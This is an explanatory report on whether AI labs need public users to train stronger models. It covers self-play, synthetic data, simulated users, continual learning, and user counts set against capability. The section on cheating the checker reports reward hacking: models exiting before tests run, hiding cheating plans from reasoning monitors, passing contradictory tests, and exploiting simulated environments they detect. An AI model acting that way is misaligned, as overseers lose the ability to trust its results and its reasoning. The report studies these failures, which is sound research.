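Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model in both roles and started from a single trivial program that returns whatever it receives. The proposer writes short Python programs and turns them into puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. Running the program reveals whether the solver is right. The proposer's reward depends on how hard the puzzle was:

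proposer's reward = 1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds

A puzzle earns a reward of 0.875 if the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, and nothing if the solver always gets it right. Training only on programming tasks, none of them written by humans, raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on maths tests.

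*R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), replaces the Python check with a majority vote. Its solver answers each maths question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points on maths tests and 7.5 on general reasoning. But as the questions got harder, the share of majority answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. A lab that relied on this method for long would train on more and more mistakes.

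Both methods start with models that have already learned from an enormous amount of human text. The results also come from Alibaba's Qwen models, which can improve even with poor rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a maths test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for other model families. Some of the gains from self-play therefore probably came from abilities that Qwen already had but rarely used.

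### Environments that models build

Models can also build the simulated workplaces that labs otherwise buy. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek had an agent fill a database with information, write tools for using it, and propose a task with a program to check the answer. The agent gradually made the tasks harder and added tools when it needed them. This produced 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and the best competitor 62%, so the tasks were hard even for stronger models. Training on the tasks improved performance on outside tests of tool use, whereas reinforcement learning on coding and search alone did not.

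Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied self-play to real software. Their agent adds a bug to a project and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. The agent then has to repair the software, with the removed tests as its only description of what is wrong. It gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real bugs, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a version trained on bug reports and tests written by people.

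This comes close to replacing user complaints about broken code. It still needs software that people wrote, but a lab can download that without having any users. An agent may not invent the kinds of bugs that arise when a customer uses a program in a way its developers never imagined.

### Another model as the judge

No program can decide whether a condolence letter is tactful. For such tasks, a lab can ask another model to compare answers or score them against written criteria. In 2022 Anthropic introduced an early version, constitutional AI, in which a model judged answers against a list of principles. In 2023 Google researchers found that training a summariser on a model's preferences worked about as well as training it on people's. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to the original model's 71% of the time with model preferences and 73% with human preferences.

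AI feedback can also help with proofs written in ordinary language, where a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that looks for flaws in a proof and a second model that checks whether those flaws are real. Experts graded proofs for the verifier's initial training, but automatic labels replaced their grades entirely in the last two rounds. With a lot of computation per problem, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human scored 90.

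Proofs suit this approach because a flaw, once somebody points it out, is usually easy to confirm. A judge of condolence letters has no similar way to confirm a flaw, and AI judges miss many of the faults that users notice. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that in science, synthetic data cannot easily fill the gaps, because testing a claim often requires a physical experiment. A lab without users could run experiments, but not as quickly as it checks proofs.

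### Mathematics as the strongest case

A program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaProof, one of the best-documented examples of training with an automatic checker. A model translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and was rewarded when Lean verified its proofs. In 2024 AlphaProof helped Google DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

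In 2026 AI settled much harder questions. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is computationally hard to find approximations even slightly better than the standard ones. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

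The developers have disclosed little about how they trained these models. OpenAI (2026) describes the May model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. It may well have learned from chats, among many other things, but it could have found the tools for its proof in books and papers. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew these tools well, though their use on a question about points in a plane was surprising.

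OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort for the October results, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and promises statistics on how many problems the model attempted. It doesn't describe the training data, and it identifies the model only by a link to the Navier–Stokes announcement, in which OpenAI could not rule out that two mathematicians' de-identified data had helped improve its models.

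According to OpenAI, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof began training only on 28 August, and a further-trained version replaced it during the effort, which produced the proof on 5 September. The public had no access to that model, so its improvement can't have depended on public reactions to its answers. Users' conversations with earlier models could still have supplied problems, ideas or examples.

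Ratings from users would also have been a poor guide to such proofs. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a day after the October release, that hardly anyone had understood any of them. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, told him that the proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". An expert going by first impressions might have rejected a proof that Lean accepts. Some of the results have no Lean version, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues".

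Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A human expert therefore contributed a great deal, but he was an employee, and a lab with no customers could also hire one.

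That explains how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, but not what Claude was trained on. Anthropic can train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, so user data may have contributed. The best argument that labs can do without users in mathematics is that the published methods work without them and the reward doesn't depend on human opinion. The 2026 results fit that argument well, but they come from two companies with millions of users, neither of which has reported training a comparable model without user data.

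### Cheating the checker

A program that computes a reward can have loopholes, and a model that makes millions of attempts is likely to find them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes how a coding model that OpenAI researchers were training learned to end a program before the tests ran, which the system counted as a pass. When the researchers penalised the model for planning such tricks in its written reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its plans.

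*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this tendency by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. The automatic grader would have given those solutions full marks, although a user who had asked for the original behaviour would probably have noticed that the code did something else.

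It is much harder to get a wrong answer past Lean than past a set of software tests, but Lean checks only the statement it receives. If a translation from English leaves out a condition, a valid proof may answer an easier question than the one intended. People can check a one-page statement even when nobody can read the 17 million lines that follow, and this is a large part of why mathematics works so well as a source of training signal. A business application rarely has a complete one-page statement of what it should do.

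### Does a model get worse by learning from models?

Training on model-written data can lose rare information. Suppose a model mentions a certain disease in one of every 1,000 documents it writes, and each new model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of those documents mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and if that happens, no later model can learn about it. If each model mentions the disease at the same rate as its training documents did, the chance of losing it within ten generations is about 84%.

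Language models can get worse when each version trains on text generated by the one before, a decline researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated this in a small language model. Keeping just 10% of the original human text made the decline much milder.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model, they compared replacing the data each round with adding new synthetic data to everything collected before. Here c is the error after the first round:

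error after n rounds, replacing the data = c × n

error after n rounds, keeping all the data ≤ c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, the error is 10c if developers replace the data but at most 1.55c if they keep it, and with the data kept it never rises above about 1.65c. However, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed that even when real and synthetic data are mixed, as little as 1% of poor synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting as the dataset grows.

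In practice, the value of synthetic data depends on how developers make it and what they discard. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* recommends grounding, which means giving the model a real document to work from. When asked for stories about a historical event, Claude chose the Lighthouse of Alexandria three times out of four. Giving it a different encyclopedia article for each request would force it to vary. The essay also recommends verification, such as keeping a software repair only if the tests pass. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) found that models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone.

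The risk of collapse is therefore a weak argument that labs need public users. The real data in these experiments came from books, encyclopedias and web pages, which a lab can get without a chatbot. A proof checker also adds information that the model's own output lacks, because it rejects the model's mistakes before they enter the training data. The danger is greater for advice and conversation, where the only filter may be the model's own judgment of its output.

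### Can a model play the user?

To simulate conversations with customers, a lab can give a language model a goal and some private information, and tell it to answer as a customer would. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight such practice settings in *UserRL*. In one, the agent has to plan a trip for a traveller who doesn't reveal every preference at the start. The simulated traveller classifies each message from the agent, for example as a question about preferences, then writes a suitable reply. Fixed rules track progress on the task, so a failed booking cannot count as a success just because the traveller is polite, as could happen with a polite customer in Kongsilp's simulation.

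A good question often earns nothing when the agent asks it, but makes a later success possible. Qian and colleagues' best method therefore scores the conversation as a whole and gives every turn the same credit:

conversation score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward on one turn, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight. If γ were 0.8, a point on the second turn would count as 0.80 and a point on the sixth as 0.33. The agent therefore learns to ask useful questions without dragging out the conversation.

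The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o wrote both sides. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in five of the settings and used GPT-4o to simulate the user in the final tests.

| Setting | In training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Yes | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Working out a number rule | Yes | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Customer service with tools | Yes | 0.04 | 0.20 |
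| Uncovering a story's hidden twist | Yes | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Persuading someone | Yes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Guessing what the user has in mind | No | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Clarifying a vague request | No | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Answering questions with a search tool | No | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The model improved a lot at the tasks it had practised and much less at the others. In the guessing game, its score rose from 0.49 to 0.61, which is five more correct guesses out of 41. Some of the improvement may have come from imitating GPT-4o, a stronger model, rather than from practising with simulated users.

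Qian and colleagues then replaced the simulated user with real people in two of the games. The trained 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78 in the guessing game and from 0.18 to 0.30 in the story game. This is encouraging, but the people made the games easier by volunteering hints, such as that an event had happened in the past, "but not that far". GPT-4o, the simulated user, typically answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The researchers tested only trained models with real people, so an untrained model might have benefited just as much. People playing a guessing game are also very different from impatient customers who want refunds.

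Simulated users can also make tasks too easy. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous and colleagues (2025) trained a model on users' messages from WildChat to write like them. GPT-4o solved 57.4% of maths and programming problems when helping this simulated user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Assistants have learned to be clear and cooperative, so they are poor at imitating people who forget details or explain a problem in pieces. Better assistants even made worse simulated users in the study, so this won't necessarily improve as models become more capable.

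*CollabLLM* (Wu et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that such training helps real people. A simulated user continued each conversation for several turns, and the model was rewarded for answers that led to a good result later in the conversation. When 201 people used the trained model to write documents, their satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and they spent 10.4% less time. This user study covered only an 8-billion-parameter model and a fairly short writing task.

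Simulated users are also convenient for research that would otherwise need the same person to take part for weeks. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained their models on real chats but used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to one person's preferences.

A lab without users could build simulated users from public conversations, as Naous and colleagues did. But WildChat has few examples of people supervising an agent for hours, so the lab would have to record volunteers doing that or rely on a model to predict, without that data, how such people behave.

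## What could an AI learn from real work that simulation cannot teach?

A simulated customer can react only in ways that its developers know about or that the model playing the part has already learned. Real customers are less predictable, and experienced employees are useful partly because they have learned how customers behave. Several prominent researchers therefore expect models to need more contact with the outside world as they move from short, checkable tasks to projects that last for months.

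The reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton make the broadest version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think models that learn only from human writing and ratings will struggle to surpass what people already know. If an expert scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the model isn't rewarded for a strategy the expert underrates. They would instead base rewards on consequences, such as profits, exam results or a person's resting heart rate. People can supply these rewards too, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good rather than whether the recipe looked promising.

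Their main recent example, AlphaProof, learned from a proof checker rather than from users. Jin and colleagues extend the argument to the public, reasoning that AI systems exist to help people and so must learn from them. But a lab needs outside users only for experience it can't get itself.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor believe that much valuable knowledge is inaccessible to labs. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their remark that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but haven't put into words. For instance, an accounts clerk may know which supplier's invoices need a second look, and an expert who writes a training task about invoices could easily leave this out.

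*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel objects that nobody would build a training system for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

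Clients' expectations can be just as hard to specify. A consultant's report may be correct and still fail because the client's board wants to read about the risks first. The consultant learns this at the meeting and puts the risks first in the next report.

But knowing what one board likes doesn't help with another. This kind of learning mostly helps the AI serve one user and doesn't make frontier models more capable. Working out quickly what any new board wants would be a more general skill.

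Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that he imagined an AI like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an excellent student who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He said its deployment would include a period of trial and error. A lab might therefore be able to build the AI in private, but the AI would still need workplaces to learn each job in.

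Sutskever was still considering going straight to superintelligence without selling weaker products first. He had come to favour gradual release more, but mainly because people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it. That reason applies even if the developer learns nothing from users.

### A sales plan and its result

Suppose a company that sells ovens asks an AI agent for a sales plan. The agent suggests that the sales team spend most of its time on hotels instead of restaurants. Three months later, sales are 6% lower. An expert could have checked the plan's figures on the first day, but could not have known that sales would fall by 6%.

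A lab could simulate a million such quarters overnight, but the simulated hotels would behave as the lab's staff or models assumed. If one assumption was that one hotel in ten buys an oven after a sales call, the model being trained would learn that rate in every simulation, even if it was wrong.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can practise it from the same starting point. He thinks this matters as much as being able to check the result. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item from Amazon is easy, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that practised on its checkout page. A lab can build a copy of that page for agents to practise on, but not a faithful copy of an election or the hotel industry.

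Real results are scarce and noisy. Suppose the hotel plan truly raises sales by 5% on average, but companies' sales typically vary by 20% for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a lab would need:

companies per plan = 2 × (2.8 × 20 / 5)² ≈ 250

The lab would therefore have to randomly assign about 500 companies to the new plan or the old one and wait a quarter to learn one fact about selling ovens. The table compares the lab's options. Two of the figures come from the data supplier OOAK, which had signed up about 70 companies and paid $50,000 for its cheaper deals. The other numbers are invented.

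| Source | Results | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Millions a day | Customers behave as the lab assumed |
| Five years of records from 70 companies | 1,400 in total | Managers chose the plans for their own reasons |
| Paid trial with 500 companies | 500 a quarter, for $25 million | Slow and expensive |
| Public product that 10,000 companies use for sales plans, if 2% share their results | 200 a quarter | Too few results, and no random assignment |

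The public product provides few of these results because developers exclude most business data from training by default. If every company shared its results, the developer would get 10,000 a quarter, far more than it could afford to buy. Permission to see a plan's results therefore matters more than the number of people who ask for plans.

Even with enough results, it is hard to tell which of the agent's decisions mattered, because the plan may have contained forty of them and a competitor may have cut its prices in the same quarter. Earlier signals can help. Hotels reply to the first sales calls within days, though a friendly reply may not lead to an order.

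### The computer is easier to copy than the user

Train-test mismatch is the difference between the conditions a model is trained in and those it is used in. Jackson and colleagues say the mismatch is smaller in coding than in robotics, because a developer can reproduce a programmer's computer quite closely. Most of the remaining mismatch comes from the programmer, who oversees and directs the agent's work. Using a model to simulate the programmer introduces errors that training on live sessions avoids.

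By the same reasoning, the mismatch should be larger in work that depends on more people. Composer usually has to satisfy one programmer, but a sales plan has to work for the sales team, the finance director and dozens of buyers. We can't infer from Cursor's results how much live training would help with that kind of work. In coding, live training only slightly increased the share of edits that stayed in the code, so either the remaining mismatch was small or Cursor's method removed little of it.

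Models can also behave differently when they detect a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and may then try tricks that earn a better reward there. He gives no figures, but his account fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 could recognise almost all ordinary tests. A high score in a simulated office may therefore partly reflect habits that are useless or harmful in a real one. Cursor tries to prevent this by making its environments as similar as possible to users' computers.

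### Do deployed models learn on the job yet?

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, defines continual learning in AI agents as using experience to update the model's weights, information stored outside them, or both. In simplified form:

(weights, memory) + experience → (new weights, new memory)

In practice, usually only an AI's memory changes after deployment. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it. When Claude remembers something about a user, the software has saved a note and retrieved it. According to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), retraining after every session would cost far too much, and training on a few recent sessions tends to damage a model's general abilities. Developers instead let agents revise their instructions, notes and collections of skills.

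Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, compares teaching a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then writing down what went wrong for the next student to read. No beginner could learn to play just by reading these instructions, however good they became. He also found that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

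Notes can still help a great deal. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent with frozen weights that saved verdicts on its work and later corrections. Using Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection. Across the experiments, memory also let the agent solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. But these lessons stay in the agent's memory, so they don't improve the underlying model unless the developer also trains on them.

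Some systems do update weights. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a research system that learns from single attempts at a task. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model, and loads each new version into the running system. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the startup Engram wants to put a whole team's knowledge into a model's weights. Cursor's real-time RL already updates the weights of a commercial product, but it improves one model for everyone. Patel says no released model yet updates its weights differently for different users, because one session contains too little data for current training methods.

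Combining the two approaches may work better. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) found signs that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve how agents use their saved experience. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but these papers still describe it as an open problem.

If someone solves continual learning, keeping a model private could become a bigger disadvantage. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel points out that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February but did not release it publicly until June. With continual learning, a competitor that released a slightly worse model in February would have had four extra months of public use to learn from.

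Patel's earlier essay suggests that this advantage has diminishing returns. He expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot and the next thousand to learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. If he is right, a lab could get much of the benefit by placing a few thousand agents with selected companies.

### Could a lab get enough experience on its own?

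The labs, as Patel acknowledges, are betting instead that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different environments, will teach general skills such as recovering from mistakes and working towards a vague goal for weeks. A model with those skills could then learn the oven business on the job. Training in Surge AI's simulated computer shop also improved performance on quite different office tasks, which gives this view some support. But a grader could check the results of those tasks immediately, so they are weak evidence about work whose outcome takes months.

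A model might be able to learn from real work without changing its weights. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a developer could try to fit those six months of experience into the model's context, the text it can consider at once. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects larger systems to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

Storage is one obstacle. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older model, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. At that rate, an agent that processed 500,000 tokens a day for 125 working days would need about 20 terabytes. Newer designs can greatly reduce this, and the agent could keep only a summary, but a summary may omit details that matter later.

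A lab can also get real experience from its own research, without any customers. That research involves messy code, vague instructions and colleagues who change their minds. Feedback also comes quickly. If experiments give results overnight, a team can test and adjust its approach about 250 times a year, compared with four times for a quarterly sales plan.

Models are already getting better at the judgement this work requires. *The Continual Learning Opportunity*, by the investment firm Flybridge, reports Anthropic's results from a test in which models choose the next step in a real experiment. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing a promising experiment takes tacit knowledge. The figures don't show whether the improvement came from Anthropic's own research, its customers' data or something else.

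Patel doubts that a lab can automate its research first and then have the automated researchers solve continual learning. He finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to create that ability. He also argues that if labs expected this plan to work soon, they would not pay to teach models to make PowerPoint slides. The second argument is weak because customers pay for PowerPoint skills whatever a lab expects from its research.

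In a guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that an AI system's improvements to its own design cannot remove outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. A better learning method would not make a hotel decide on an oven any sooner. But it could let a model learn from fewer hotels, and a lab can work on that in private.

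## Do developers with more users have stronger models?

Developers with more users do not reliably have stronger models. OpenAI has the most users and one of the strongest models, but Anthropic has an equally strong model with less than a quarter as many users. Meta released what it called its first frontier model more than a year after its assistant had reached a billion users. Even a close correlation between user numbers and model strength would be hard to interpret, because strong models attract users and users bring in money for computing power.

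### Eight developers compared

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. At the index's launch, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete. In late October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

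Two other measures cover all eight developers in the table below. One is the mid-July Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. The other is the share of attempts at tax work that met at least 95% of the grading criteria in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tested models available in the autumn.

OpenAI's user figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Google's comes from Kanchwala's *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'*. The figures for Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The Chinese analytics firm QuestMobile estimated DeepSeek's figure, and Alibaba and Moonshot announced their own.

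| Developer, by number of users | Users | Main use | General score | Rank in July | Tax work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week, December 2026 | Personal chat, some coding and business | ECI 169 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Google | 1 billion a month, August 2026 | Assistant, mostly on Android phones | ECI 166 | 6–8 | 3.2% |
| Meta | 1 billion a month, May 2025 | Assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram | Intelligence Index 51 | 5 | 6.0% |
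| Anthropic | 245 million a month, May 2026 | Coding and business, growing personal use | ECI 169 | 1 | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek | 145 million a month, September 2025 | Chat, mostly in China | Intelligence Index below 51 | 6–8 | 1.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 117 million a month, March 2026 | Chat, partly inside X | Intelligence Index 54 | 4 | 5.0% |
| Alibaba | 100 million a month, January 2026 | Chat, mostly in China | Intelligence Index below 51 | 6–8 | 0% |
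| Moonshot | 36 million a month, October 2024 | Chat and coding | Intelligence Index 57 | 3 | 0% |

### Which user counts can be compared?

OpenAI counts people who use ChatGPT each week, while the others count monthly users, so its lead is larger than it looks. But its total may include some people more than once. OpenAI identified visitors without an account by their browser cookies, according to a footnote in its 2025 study of ChatGPT use, which Radar Digital cites in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Someone who used a phone and a laptop without logging in would count twice.

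Google and Meta put their assistants inside products that billions of people already had. According to Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app*, most of Gemini's growth came from its installation on Android devices. SpaceX doesn't explain in its stock-market filing how it counts people who use Grok inside X.

The fairest comparison comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which used one method to estimate monthly users for three of the assistants in May 2026. It estimated about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Google itself reported 900 million for Gemini that month.

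The Chinese figures are the weakest. Alibaba's app has probably grown since January, and Moonshot's count is older than any of its current models.

### The rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

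Here n is the number of developers. Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored below 51 in July, so each gets the average of sixth, seventh and eighth place, which is 7. Google ranks second in users and 7th in capability, a difference of 5, or 25 when squared. From top to bottom of the table, the squared differences are 1, 25, 4, 9, 4, 4, 0 and 25, and they add up to 72. The correlation is therefore 1 − 432/504, or 0.14. On tax work it is 0.54. The formula is slightly inexact when ranks are tied.

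The next table repeats the calculation with one developer removed each time.

| Removed | July index | Tax work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI | −0.18 | 0.67 |
| Google | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Anthropic | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Alibaba | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Moonshot | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With eight developers, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and none of these does. A single release can also change the result. If Gemini 4 Argon moved Google up to third and the others kept their July order, the first correlation would rise from 0.14 to 0.48, although Google's audience had hardly changed.

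### Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese labs

Anthropic is the clearest case against a simple link between user numbers and model capability. According to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT had 4.5 times as many users as Claude in May, but OpenAI and Anthropic had the same ECI score five months later. Anthropic had also led the index in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when far fewer people used its products.

Meta's assistant passed a billion monthly users in May 2025, and its apps had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). But Mark Zuckerberg described Muse Wonder, which Meta launched that quarter, as "our first frontier model". By his description, a billion users had not been enough to put Meta at the frontier. Many of the assistant's users may have only asked it quick questions in WhatsApp, which would give Meta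 little to learn from.

Moonshot came third in July with the smallest known audience of the eight. Chinese labs also publish the weights of many of their models, so other companies can run the models and receive the conversations instead of the lab. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed none of the tax tasks to the required standard. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for well-known tests, so general scores may understate the gap to the leaders. The tax test is narrow, though, and a capable model could fail it if its lab had never worked on tax.

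### Do coding and agent work predict capability better?

A programmer who works with an agent all day probably teaches a developer more than someone who asks for a recipe once a month. The developers publish too little to rank all eight by professional coding use. In one assumed ranking, Anthropic comes first, OpenAI second and SpaceXAI third because of its work with Cursor, and the others stay in the same order as before. This ranking would raise the correlation with the July index from 0.14 to 0.57, which is still below 0.74.

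Results by subject only partly fit this explanation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores from an earlier version of the ECI. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software and GPT-6 Astra scored 164, a lead that Anthropic's strength with programmers could help explain. But Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, which few customers pay for.

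Anthropic's stock-market filing also lists 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). But the company excludes most business work from training by default, so these customers contribute mainly money, complaints and guidance on what to build.

Counting tokens is useful because it gives more weight to heavy users. Google's API handled about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026). At 500,000 tokens per attempt at a difficult task, that would be enough for 44,000 attempts every minute. Yet Google was not among the six labs that had reached 51 on the Intelligence Index that month. Token counts also don't show how difficult the work is, since an agent can use millions of tokens to sort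 invoices.

### What else could produce a correlation?

Strong models attract users, and programmers can switch models in minutes. A lab that releases the best coding model may therefore have the most coding users a few months later, even if it never trains on their data. Because coding use follows capability so quickly, it is particularly hard to interpret.

Users also pay for computing power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to compute. A lab with more customers could therefore have better models because it can buy more compute, even if it learns nothing from those customers.

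Copying between developers, by contrast, could make the correlation understate how much users contribute to AI progress as a whole. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, and DeepSeek of collecting more than 150,000. If users had helped improve Claude, and Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, Moonshot would get some of the benefit without having those users.

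### Algorithms and compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in December 2026 that point to a different cause. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, something after pretraining probably caused the difference.

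Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives some of his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. All three came out before Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default, so the gain did not depend on that policy. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. OpenAI released them within two months of each other and had the same users to learn from, so the number of users can't explain the difference.

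Kaplan's figures don't rule out a contribution from users. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and rewards, and some of these could have come from customers. The scores also come from tests with different settings. But the figures help show how a lab with fewer users could catch up if it found a better training method.

Computing power alone is not a sufficient explanation either. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest models, such as Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. A lab also needs compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a small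 final training run does not mean that the research behind it used little compute.

### Did capability follow users over time?

If user data were decisive, a developer's models should improve relative to its rivals' after it gains users and fall behind after it loses them. The evidence that this happens is mixed.

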